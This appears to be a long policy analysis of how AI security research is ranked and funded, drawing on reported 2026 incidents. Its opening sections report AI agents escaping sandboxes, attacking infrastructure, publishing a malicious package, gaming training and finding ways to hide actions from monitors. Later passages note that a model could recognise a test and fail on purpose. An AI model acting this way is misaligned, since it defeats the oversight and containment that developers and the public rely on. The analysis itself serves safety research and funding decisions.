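None of the general pauses lasted until December. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this was 11 days after the second pause began. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. In the earlier example, a year's delay lowered the risk of catastrophe by 5 points. At that rate, 25 days would lower it by about a third of a point, and only if every leading developer had stopped at the same time. By 1 December AISI had tested a later version of the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

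The changes to security seem to have lasted longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training without internet access, after having teams of agents try to break out of its systems and fixing the flaws they found. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so its review of past activity had found far more cases than the handful that made the news.

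METR and Redwood Research said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers haven't checked the patches, so outsiders can't yet confirm how well they work.

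The models may have improved too. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows whether they would be more careful on the real internet.

### Whether security produced the warnings

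The breaches show that AIs can fail visibly before they are able to cause a catastrophe, and that developers will make some sacrifices in response, but not that stronger barriers produce such warnings. Anthropic's models got online through a connection that should have been closed, and AISI's test allowed internet access from the start. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the company let agents it meant to isolate share a service and ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. With those safeguards on, its models attack infrastructure in such tests less than a hundredth as often. Better isolation would probably have prevented most of these incidents, and the public would then have had no warning from them.

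A defence can also work without warning anyone. The public software library where Mythos 5 published its malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but nobody connected the package with Claude until Anthropic searched its records in July. The attempt on the Department of Education's website may fit the argument best, because the site withstood the attempt and an outside organisation reported the incident. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the agents were its own.

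Most of the warnings came from monitoring, stored transcripts and people willing to publish what they found. Spending money on these is therefore more likely to produce warnings than spending it on stronger barriers, which have the separate benefit of preventing harm. The events of spring 2026 also suggest that warnings are useful only if somebody has the authority to act on them. In June, OpenAI had alarms and records but no rule that required people to stop the test.

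Developers can also find problems before they cause an accident. In February, months before anyone knew about the breaches, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview learning to game its training and discarded three days of work. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what would happen, and the model broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated companies. Before training resumed in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, which also revealed flaws without harming anyone.

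Deliberate tests like these partly replace the small accidents that good defences prevent. They are less useful against an AI that can wait, because it could recognise the test and fail on purpose.

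## How researchers have ranked security work

Researchers have published many lists of work that would make AI safer. Most include some security work, but very few compare it with the other items. The clearest comparison is in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Researchers rated security, alignment and evaluations on the same two scales.

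### What the survey measured

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written papers in those areas, to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. Each chose the broad categories they knew about and rated only the areas in those categories.

The experts rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

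O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two average scores, for a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each scale. They did not score neglectedness, the usual third factor, separately. It can still affect the result, because $10 million usually buys less progress in a crowded field and a careful rater would allow for that.

### High importance, low tractability

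Five kinds of security work show the main result, with the survey's top-ranked area for comparison:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (limiting who and what can reach a model's weights) | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Supply-chain integrity (checking that nobody has altered the hardware or software) | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 41 |
| Confidential computing (running models inside protected hardware) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
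| Weight security (encrypting and isolating the weights) | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 |
| Preventing self-exfiltration (stopping a model from copying its own weights out) | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 58 |
| Forecasting which new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |

On importance alone, access control would have tied for third place, and three of the other security areas would have been in the top 13. Their tractability scores lowered their overall ranks. Only four of the 76 areas scored lower on tractability than access control and preventing self-exfiltration.

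Access control and tests for deception and scheming, for example, both scored 4.75 for importance. The experts gave the tests 4.25 for tractability, so the tests came third, with a product of 20.19. Access control came 44th only because the experts thought $10 million could achieve less there.

These five areas exaggerate the contrast because they are among the nine that O'Brien and colleagues singled out for scoring much higher on importance than on tractability. The 13 areas in the survey's two security categories average 4.03 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, compared with 3.82 and 3.53 for all 76 areas. The experts thought security was somewhat more important than the average area and somewhat harder to advance on a small budget.

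### What a low score for tractability means

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that security needs larger and longer programmes. For the first two years after their survey, they recommend spending up to $10 million on independent evaluations, tools for overseeing AIs and places to test groups of agents. For two to five years after the survey, they recommend coordinated programmes costing more than $10 million on subjects such as supply chains and confidential computing, which they think governments are best placed to fund. In a later memo, Kraprayoon (2025), a co-author of the survey, asked the American government to set priorities for research on AI assurance and security, including the security of hardware and infrastructure.

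The advice makes sense for projects with a high minimum cost. Ten million dollars can pay a team to write tests for two years, but it won't get a new security feature into a commercial AI chip. However, the experts never rated what $100 million would achieve. An expert might have given access control a low score because the budget was too small, because the work has to happen inside AI companies that outsiders can't direct, or because the problem seemed nearly unsolvable. More money would help in the first case, might help in the second, and would be mostly wasted in the third.

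Suppose a government has $200 million to spend on either one security programme or twenty evaluation projects at $10 million each. The security programme is the better choice only if it removes more risk than all twenty projects together. It might well do so, because the twentieth evaluation project would probably add much less than the first, whereas a secure chip protects nothing until it is finished. But the survey's figures aren't enough to tell, because they cover only the first $10 million.

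O'Brien and colleagues recruited mostly people who publish in the areas they rated, and who therefore have a reason to exaggerate what a grant would achieve. Those who rated security still gave much of it low marks for tractability, which counts in the scores' favour.

### The security work that came near the top

Some work that security engineers would recognise as their own did very well:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
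|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Testing AIs' hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Security among groups of AI agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 | 4.25 | 9 |
| Controlling models that developers don't trust | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |

Most of the higher-ranked work involves monitoring or measuring AIs, and it needs software and skilled people more than new hardware. The lower-ranked areas mostly involve building barriers to keep people or AIs out. People could therefore cite the survey for or against security, depending on whether they count monitoring as part of security.

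The distinction matters for boxing, which the survey splits between several areas. Preventing a model from copying itself out ranked 58th, but monitoring agents and controlling untrusted models ranked 4th and 15th. Control research, which Redwood Research pioneered, aims to keep a developer safe even if its own model is working against it. These ratings fit the earlier argument that a barrier that will eventually fail is more useful with an alarm. Monitoring agents and security among groups of agents were also two of the five areas on which the experts agreed most.

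The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lends some support to these choices, since better monitoring and better separation between agents might have prevented it. One attack can't validate a ranking of 76 areas, but the experts had rated both subjects highly more than a year earlier.

Respondents thought extra money would help monitoring a great deal. But they noted that tools for watching AI agents overlap with surveillance tools, so they wanted funders to favour monitoring that governments don't directly control.

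### How much a few ratings can change

Between four and seven people rated each of the five kinds of security work in the first table. With so few raters, one person's rating can change an area's rank by many places. Four people rated the tractability of access control. If one of them had rated it one point higher, its average would have risen from 2.75 to 3.00 and its product from 13.06 to 14.25, moving it from 44th place to 34th. Two extra points from the same person would have put it 26th. The top-ranked area's position is no more certain, because only three people rated its importance.

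Different people also rated different fields. A specialist in secure hardware could rate secure hardware and never look at alignment. If security specialists score more harshly than people who design evaluations, their fields' ratings would differ even if the fields deserved the same score. O'Brien and colleagues promised anonymity, so they couldn't check whether people favoured their own areas. They asked about expertise, and 84% of those who answered chose machine learning, AI, computer science or engineering. Security wasn't a separate option, so the answers don't show how many of them had defended a real network.

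Another problem with multiplying the scores is that it treats a tractability of 4.25 as about one and a half times as good as 2.75, but the experts were rating how strongly they agreed with a statement, not an amount of progress. If each extra point stood for three times as much progress, a gap of 1.5 points would mean about five times as much (3^1.5), and tests for deception would beat access control by far more than the products suggest. A different conversion could shrink their lead, and the survey gives no reason to prefer one conversion over another.

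### What the experts were not asked

The survey's threshold for severe harm is low for a debate about human extinction. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, according to a US government estimate, and nearly all of its victims recovered. An expert who worries about events of that size has good reason to rate access control highly, whether or not it would help against a superintelligence. Someone who thinks almost all of the risk comes from superintelligence could therefore accept every score in the survey and still rank security last.

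No question dealt directly with superintelligence. The experts rated how much solving the problem of self-exfiltration would help, but not whether anyone could solve it for an AI far cleverer than its developers. The tractability score of 2.75 suggests some doubt, but it refers to progress over two years on a modest budget, so it doesn't measure whether experts think containment can work.

The survey also left out much of what this debate counts as security. O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on models and their immediate surroundings. They included data centres and chips, but not hardening power grids and hospitals or using AI to find and fix flaws in ordinary software. Of the four kinds of security work, the survey therefore covers protecting AI developers thoroughly and boxing in part, but barely covers hardening or AI for cyberdefence.

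### Where the experts disagreed most

O'Brien and colleagues list the ten areas whose ratings varied most. Four of them concern secure hardware and infrastructure:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 2.21 |
| Tamper-proofing and seals that reveal tampering | 3.57 | 3.57 | 1.95 |
| Monitoring built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 1.93 |
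| Chips that compute on encrypted data | 3.57 | 3.00 | 1.81 |

A variance of 2.21 means that ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.5 points, on a scale that spans only four points. For monitoring agents, the variance was 0.47, a typical difference of about 0.7 points.

Data-centre security's average importance rating of 4.14 does not show how much the seven experts disagreed. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit the published figures. Either five experts gave it the top score and two gave it a 2, or four gave it the top score, two gave it a 4 and one gave it a 1. In both cases, most of the group rated it highly, but one or two people thought the work would do little to prevent severe harm.

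O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the experts fundamentally disagree about how to make progress on hardware security. The experts RAND interviewed about its security levels also disagreed about hardware limits on outgoing data. An expert who expects states to steal weights within a few years will rate secure data centres very differently from one who expects rivals to train equally good models of their own. If such assumptions explain the split, asking more experts will give a more precise average but won't reduce the disagreement. It would be more useful to ask the same seven people what they expect to happen if the security work isn't done. O'Brien and colleagues come close to proposing this when they call for follow-up workshops on the reasons behind the ratings.

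### A ranking of security projects against each other

The newest ranking comes from Gekker and colleagues, whose scores for a national deterrence strategy and an open library of guidance appeared earlier. They compared security projects only with each other, so their results can't show whether security deserves more priority than alignment. The results may, however, help explain why some security work scored so badly for tractability in 2025.

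Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that the most cost-effective projects were basic ones the field still lacks, such as shared resources, agreed ways of assessing security and procedures for responding to incidents. The most important projects tended to need joint action by governments and AI companies, or deep technical research, for example on getting confidential computing into wide use. Many of the most important projects were also among the hardest to carry out.

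This is much the same result as in the 2025 survey, though it came from a different panel using a different formula. The two results aren't fully independent, because both methods are designed to give lower scores to work that takes a lot of effort. Still, Gekker and colleagues give reasons for the difficulty that have little to do with unsolved science. Even where a fix exists, cost, distribution and a lack of capable staff can delay or prevent its use. AI companies also face attacks by states, which no company can deal with alone. These reasons favour the more hopeful interpretations of a low tractability score, in which the work is possible but nobody has yet organised or paid for it.

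Incident response looks like a particularly good choice after the Hugging Face attack, because requiring staff to act on alerts costs far less than building a secure data centre.

### Systemic safety

Some researchers have given security a specific place in their agendas without scoring it. In 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sorted research into four problems: robustness (withstanding unusual or hostile inputs), monitoring (noticing when something is wrong), alignment (getting models to pursue the right goals) and systemic safety (addressing dangers in the wider setting in which people use AI). Systemic safety includes using machine learning for cyberdefence and using AI to help institutions make better decisions.

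The reasoning is that even a well-aligned model that works perfectly can contribute to a disaster if hackers seize it or frightened leaders misuse it in a crisis. Better cyberdefence lowers those risks even if alignment research makes no progress. Machine-learning researchers can also contribute to it with the skills they already have.

That is a good case for including cyberdefence on the list, but a weaker one for putting it near the top. Project Glasswing showed that companies already pay for AI that finds flaws, and by 2026 the shortage was in people to fix them. The same techniques can also help attackers. Patching tools are safer than tools that find new flaws, because a patch is of little use to an attacker once everyone has installed it. The 2021 agenda doesn't estimate how much an extra dollar would achieve in each of its four areas, so a funder can't use it to choose between them.

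### Security as the second line of defence

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, comes closer to setting an order of priority. Its lead author is Rohin Shah, who argued in 2019 that securing a hostile AI should be the last resort. The paper treats human misuse and misalignment separately and gives security a different position in each.

Security is one of the main defences against misuse. The developer first tests whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, the developer protects the weights from theft, restricts who may use the abilities and watches for abuse. The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is training and overseeing the model so that it doesn't become misaligned. The second is monitoring the model and controlling its access, to limit the damage in case the first has failed, much as a company might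 protect itself from an employee it can't trust.

Like Shah's 2019 order of preference, this plan doesn't specify how to divide a budget. It is also based on his earlier assumption that AI will improve without sudden large jumps, so it develops his view more than it reverses it.

### Lists that everyone can sign

Other well-known agendas show that researchers widely accept the need for security, but not how much they would give up for it. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, reports a survey of 51 experts on 50 statements about what AGI developers should do. One statement was that a developer's security should improve along with its models until it could withstand attacks by states. On average, the experts agreed with all 50 statements.

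Such broad agreement is useful to a regulator who wants to know which rules experts would support, but less useful to someone with a limited budget, because experts can endorse one measure without giving up another. An expert could strongly support better security, outside audits and safety research while believing that one of them would prevent ten times as many deaths as the others.

The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a 2025 meeting of researchers from several countries, also does not rank research directions. Its first edition sorted research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are running. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither it nor similar overviews tried to rank research directions. Researchers from rival countries can sign such a document partly because it doesn't place anyone's field last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus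 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on secure infrastructure for evaluations and another on assessing the risk of losing control. It appeared in July, the same month OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation.

Government interest in a ranked list of security work is growing, at least in the United States. The National Science Foundation requested a two-day meeting in April 2026 to identify research priorities for securing AI, and the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) set out the plans for it. The plans covered how to measure AI security and adapt existing security tools. The applications they mention are scientific research, drug discovery and financial services, so the meeting's priorities might differ from those of someone trying to prevent an AI takeover.

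### Surveys of policies and risks

Some recent surveys ranked the alternatives to security or the dangers it might reduce. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study for RAND. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Twenty-four American experts assessed 11 kinds of law and policy over three rounds in early 2025.

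The experts weren't enthusiastic about any of the options. The most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what ranked lowest. The experts thought broad federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and became more doubtful about the feasibility of most options as the study went on.

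The experts never compared security with governance, but if strict laws are as unlikely as they thought, moving money from security to governance might achieve less than its supporters hope. The options the experts preferred also resemble ordinary security practice, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws and follow standards that no law requires. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers who look for problems, which would help people who test AI systems for security flaws. But O'Brien and colleagues wanted governments to pay for the largest security programmes, and a government that won't pass laws about catastrophic risk may not fund protection against it either.

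MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a much larger Delphi study, ranked the dangers themselves. It names dangerous capabilities, competition between developers and the use of AI in weapons as the most severe. The forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports that the study's 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, 10,000 times O'Brien and colleagues' threshold.

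These rankings supply only part of the first factor in the three-factor product. Security could reduce two of MIT's three leading risks by preventing the theft of dangerous models, and its effect on competition is disputed. The experts also estimated the risks with "pragmatic", cost-effective mitigations in place. The difference between the two estimates suggests how much such mitigations might achieve together, but not how much security would contribute.

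For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals on subjects such as loss of control and the military use of AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* warns that safety will probably continue to come second to rapid development. This forecast of what governments will do gives little indication of which work would help most.

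IST's survey closed before the public learned of the 2026 breaches, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure they would have influenced the answers. The ratings that O'Brien and colleagues collected are more than a year older. If they asked the same people again, the breaches would probably raise the scores for importance. The effect on tractability is harder to guess, because AIs can now do some of the tedious work that made good access control expensive, but they can also defeat a hardened network within hours.

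## How funders, career advisers and AI developers have ranked it

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, began looking for a full-time information security expert in February 2018. It wanted someone to help its grantees protect sensitive work on AI and biology. Sixteen months later it still hadn't hired anyone, and two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, publicly urged people worried about global catastrophes to train in security.

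### From a failed search to a recommended career

Zabel and Muehlhauser worried mainly that states and other well-funded attackers would steal advanced AI. They also hoped that security specialists could use cryptography to help rival AI projects check each other's promises, and could keep research on gaps in biological defences away from people who might exploit it. Confining a hostile AI was not among their reasons. They said the post was not an official position of Open Philanthropy, but believed that most people who had studied the subject for years shared their concern about theft.

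Money alone would not have filled the job, because good candidates could already earn six or seven figures elsewhere, often running large teams, and a funder with unusual needs offered them less prestige. Open Philanthropy was also cautious about whom it hired. The new employee would learn where its grantees' systems were weak, and grantees might feel unable to refuse help from someone their funder had sent.

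Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated the demand for such specialists in 2019 at 3 to 15 people. They thought it would probably pass 25 within ten years and could plausibly pass 75.

Ladish and Heim followed with their own appeal in 2022. A commenter on their post wrote that it was an open question whether anybody could secure the development of AGI, and that it was worth finding out because many alignment plans would fail if nobody could. If the commenter is right, even people who care only about alignment have a reason to fund some security research.

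In April 2023 the advisers at 80,000 Hours added information security to their priority career paths and ranked it among the highest-impact careers they had studied. Most of the reasons in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* resemble those of 2019. Thieves could pass a careful developer's AI to reckless people, and poor security could worsen a race. AI companies had also told the advisers that security jobs were important and hard to fill.

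The remaining reason was that the choice carried little personal risk. The American government expected jobs for information security analysts to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031, so someone who never found a high-impact post would still have a valuable skill. That matters to someone choosing a career, but it doesn't affect how much risk the work removes. A funder can't set a budget from a list of careers, and where jobs are hard to fill, extra money may achieve little until more people have trained.

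Some readers doubted that the field needed many dedicated specialists. A commenter on a career review by Jarrah Bloomfield asked why an AI safety organisation couldn't hire ordinary contractors and explain its concerns to them. The reply described contractors who knew about a company's altruistic aims and still wrote a policy telling staff not to cost the company a sale. In another case, the security chief of a large technology company suggested that AI developers insure themselves against a break-in, which wouldn't help people outside the company whom a stolen model might harm. The commenter thought a consultancy could teach contractors what they were missing, so relatively few people would need the full training. Two anecdotes can't establish how common the problem is, but they fit Brundage's argument that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft.

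### The AI infrastructure security shortlist

Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, later produced a much more specific ranking, the AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist. It appeared between November 2025, when the funder took its new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and mid-February 2026. Chaver described her research as relatively shallow and the conclusions as her own, not the funder's.

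The shortlist has five problems, the first of which covers both theft and tampering. Chaver estimated how many people had contributed to each:

| Problem | Main adversary | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights and algorithms secret | Human thieves | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering | Human saboteurs | 30–50 |
| Ensuring that only authorised people can use dangerous abilities | Terrorists and other misusers | 2–10 |
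| Verifying what large groups of chips are computing | States and companies that break agreements | 20–30 |
| Getting useful work from AIs that may be untrustworthy | Misaligned or sabotaged AI | 5–15 |
| Preventing, detecting and stopping AIs that run without oversight | Misaligned AI | 1–5 |

These ranges total 88 to 150 people, consistent with Chaver's overall estimate of about 120, or perhaps 40 to 60 full-time equivalents. At the midpoints of these ranges, about 106 people had worked mainly against human adversaries and 13 mainly against AIs. The two groups overlap somewhat, since a limit on outgoing data hinders a thief as much as an AI copying itself. The imbalance is still large, even though two of the five items on her list concern AIs.

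She thought almost nobody outside the AI safety community would work on securing systems against rogue AIs, because policymakers were still somewhat reluctant to discuss the subject. If that is true, a philanthropist's money is more likely to pay for something new there than in security against thieves, which companies and governments have their own reasons to fund. Her estimates predate the Hugging Face attack, and more people probably work on rogue AIs now.

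Chaver left out two areas that she considered important but comparatively well resourced: testing AIs' hacking ability, where she counted 70 to 80 people, and protecting critical infrastructure, where she counted 150 to 200. O'Brien and colleagues' survey had ranked tests of hacking ability fifth out of 76 areas, but it didn't separately score how neglected each area was. Chaver's approach counts most against hardening, because many people already work on it for reasons unrelated to a misaligned AI.

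In under seven years, the number of workers had reached the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time, well above the 25 that Zabel and Muehlhauser thought in 2019 was likely by 2029. The comparison is rough, because they were forecasting demand for security experts, including in biology, and she was counting people who had worked on particular AI projects.

Finding suitable people was still difficult. Chaver wanted engineers with experience securing large cloud companies or government secrets, people who knew AI hardware well, and founders for new organisations. She thought that research groups such as RAND were good at defining problems and proposing solutions, but that too few organisations outside the AI companies turned those proposals into working technology. A grant for another policy report would therefore do less than one that paid engineers to build something from an existing report.

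She listed several objections and called them all reasonable. A superintelligence might evade any protection, or cost and human weakness might make good security unattainable. Fields that are even smaller might deserve the money more. Better security could also concentrate power in whoever owned the best AI, or provoke a pre-emptive strike, since a state that can't steal its rival's model may decide to destroy the data centre instead. She replied that the shortlist matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. She also pointed out that the shortlist depends less than most alignment research on how future AIs work, since a locked server room is useful whether or not the AI inside is a language model.

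### How much money followed

While interest in security was growing, Open Philanthropy's largest public call for technical research barely mentioned it. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, none of which was computer security in the ordinary sense. The call was explicitly about AIs that might pursue goals nobody gave them. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the list favoured subjects its grant evaluators knew well, so the absence of security doesn't prove that the funder thought it unimportant.

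One of the 21 areas, control evaluations, comes close to boxing. In these tests, a "red team" plays a misaligned AI and a "blue team" designs the safeguards around it. The blue team might ask the AI to write software, while the red team tries to slip in a harmful flaw without being caught. The blue team wins if it gets useful work done without being sabotaged. Open Philanthropy (2025) explained in its guide for applicants that the blue team's task is easier than blocking every attempt to trick a model, because the red team usually has to succeed before it is first caught. The earlier alarm calculation relied on the same advantage.

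In the guide, the funder preferred settings in which ordinary security measures would not be enough for the blue team to win. That makes sense for a research programme, which should pay for new knowledge, but it left the ordinary measures to others. In the section on misbehaving models, the funder stated that it was more interested in violations that arise by accident than in those an attacker deliberately causes.

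Another area, "unlearning", could limit the damage if a model's weights were stolen. Researchers would remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, so thoroughly that even someone with the weights couldn't recover it. Open Philanthropy judged that existing methods failed completely at this.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training have since grown to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It doesn't publish a separate total for security. If each full-time worker in Chaver's estimate cost $300,000 a year, together they would cost $12 million to $18 million, or 3% to 5% of the 2025 figure. Coefficient Giving may spend less than this on security, since AI companies and governments employ some of these people.

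The earlier budget comparison used an assumed figure of $100 million a year for existing spending on neglected security work. If the true figure is nearer $15 million, the next $10 million would be nearly seven times as valuable by the same method. But that would only be true if there were people to hire with the money, and finding them was Open Philanthropy's problem in 2018.

Some grants did go to security. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the funder had supported RAND's work on threats to model weights and research by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It also paid for Cybench, a widely used test of AIs' hacking ability, and for early work at Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove AI-written code correct. An earlier grant, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp*, gave the AI company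 Conjecture $223,134 to train twenty people for four weeks, or about $11,000 each. That would be good value if even a few of the twenty went on to take jobs that developers had been unable to fill.

Chaver advised people with plans for a new security organisation to apply to Coefficient Giving's call for work on AI governance. The *Request for Proposals* listed cybersecurity for model weights and rewards for people who report flaws as examples of eligible work. Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026, when it decided to have its staff spend more time looking for gaps themselves. A typical first grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The largest of these would total $4 million, less than half of the $10 million that O'Brien's experts considered too little for much progress on controlling access to weights.

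Other funders have mostly backed different kinds of security. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which draws on money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, requested research on using AI safely in cyberdefence, out of concern that defensive tools might fail or cause harm. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* sought systems with provable security and AI tools that find flaws, but the institute was changing the programme's focus and planned to fund only a few exceptional projects.

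America's National Science Foundation has a broader aim, which is to make open-source software more secure. It offered $40 million for this in 2026, divided into 40 to 60 awards, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. A new part of the programme pays for fixing flaws in existing software. This may be some of the most useful funding in this section for hardening software, because Project Glasswing had found more flaws than people could fix, although the programme was not designed with AI catastrophe in mind.

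The table lists these programmes and Coefficient Giving's recent grant to Redwood Research. It is far from complete, particularly for governments, whose military and intelligence agencies fund a great deal of security research.

| Funder | Date | Sum | Work related to security | Adversary or danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, to Conjecture | After May 2023 | $223,134 | Training 20 people | Unknown |
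| AI Safety Fund | From October 2023 | Over $10 million for all its work; security share unknown | Safe use of AI in cyberdefence | Faulty or misused defensive AI |
| Open Philanthropy, research call | Early 2025 | About $40 million for 21 areas | Control evaluations | Misaligned AI |
| Coefficient Giving, to think tanks | By October 2025 | Unknown | Protecting weights and controlling chips | Thieves and hostile states |
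| Coefficient Giving, governance call | Closed January 2026 | Usually $0.2–2 million a year for a first grant | Protecting weights; rewards for reporting flaws | Human misuse and loss of control |
| Coefficient Giving, to Redwood Research | 2026 | Over $70 million over two years | AI control, among other research | Misaligned AI |
| Foresight Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Finding flaws; provable security | Unknown |
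| National Science Foundation | Closed September 2026 | $40 million | Securing open-source software | Hackers in general |

The appeals of 2019 and 2023 were about theft, but the largest sum in the table for a single organisation goes to research on working safely with an AI that may be hostile. This is partly because funders treat control as a branch of alignment research. Philanthropists may also reasonably expect AI companies to pay for protection against theft. Chaver's head count probably omits much of Redwood's work for a reason similar to the first, since she excluded projects that rely heavily on machine-learning experiments. The unknown sums could change the funding comparison, because a few large grants to RAND might exceed all other spending on weight security. Redwood also studies how to tell whether AIs are misaligned, so only part of the $70 million pays for work that a security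 engineer would recognise as security.

### What AI developers have committed

Chaver reports that RAND's study of how to protect model weights from theft became a voluntary industry standard, and that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to it. These policies require stronger security as models become more capable.

Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The standard was meant to stop criminals and most other thieves, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended particularly strong security for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before the release of a model at its High level of capability, and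 also during the development of one at its Critical level. It covered safeguards against misaligned models as well as malicious users.

Companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, so a condition is weak evidence of priority until a company gives something up because of it. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, when early signs that Astra might be Critical contributed to the first of its two training pauses.

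Developers have also helped to plan for stronger protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a project to make SL5 achievable. Senior people from AI companies took part, along with chip makers, data-centre operators and national security officials, though taking part in planning commits a company to very little. The project's stated aims include preventing loss of control, so some people now justify SL5 partly as a defence against AIs, but the SL5 Task Force's draft standard contains no measures designed specifically for that.

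In August 2026 Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If each costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, together they cost $75 million a year, about twice the yearly value of Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood. Anthropic also moved more people than Chaver had counted in the whole field.

However, reliability work may mean keeping a product online, and privacy work may mean protecting customers' data. Neither would do much to stop a state from stealing weights or an AI from escaping, so at most 150 engineers went to security. Product engineers can fix insecure code and tighten permissions, but they don't necessarily have the experience that Chaver found scarce. The move shows that a leading developer was willing to give up some product work, but how much it lowered the risk of catastrophe depends on what the engineers did next.

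Developers' security conditions had mostly concerned thieves. After the breaches of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also put much more effort into monitoring their own models as potential adversaries, and the cost of that monitoring grows with every training run.

Protection against thieves seems to have improved less. In December the Financial Times still placed both companies at or slightly below SL3. New staff would need more than four months to change that much, especially where better security depends on chips and buildings. Monitoring can improve within weeks because it is mostly software, which may be one reason developers moved faster to guard against their own models than against foreign spies.
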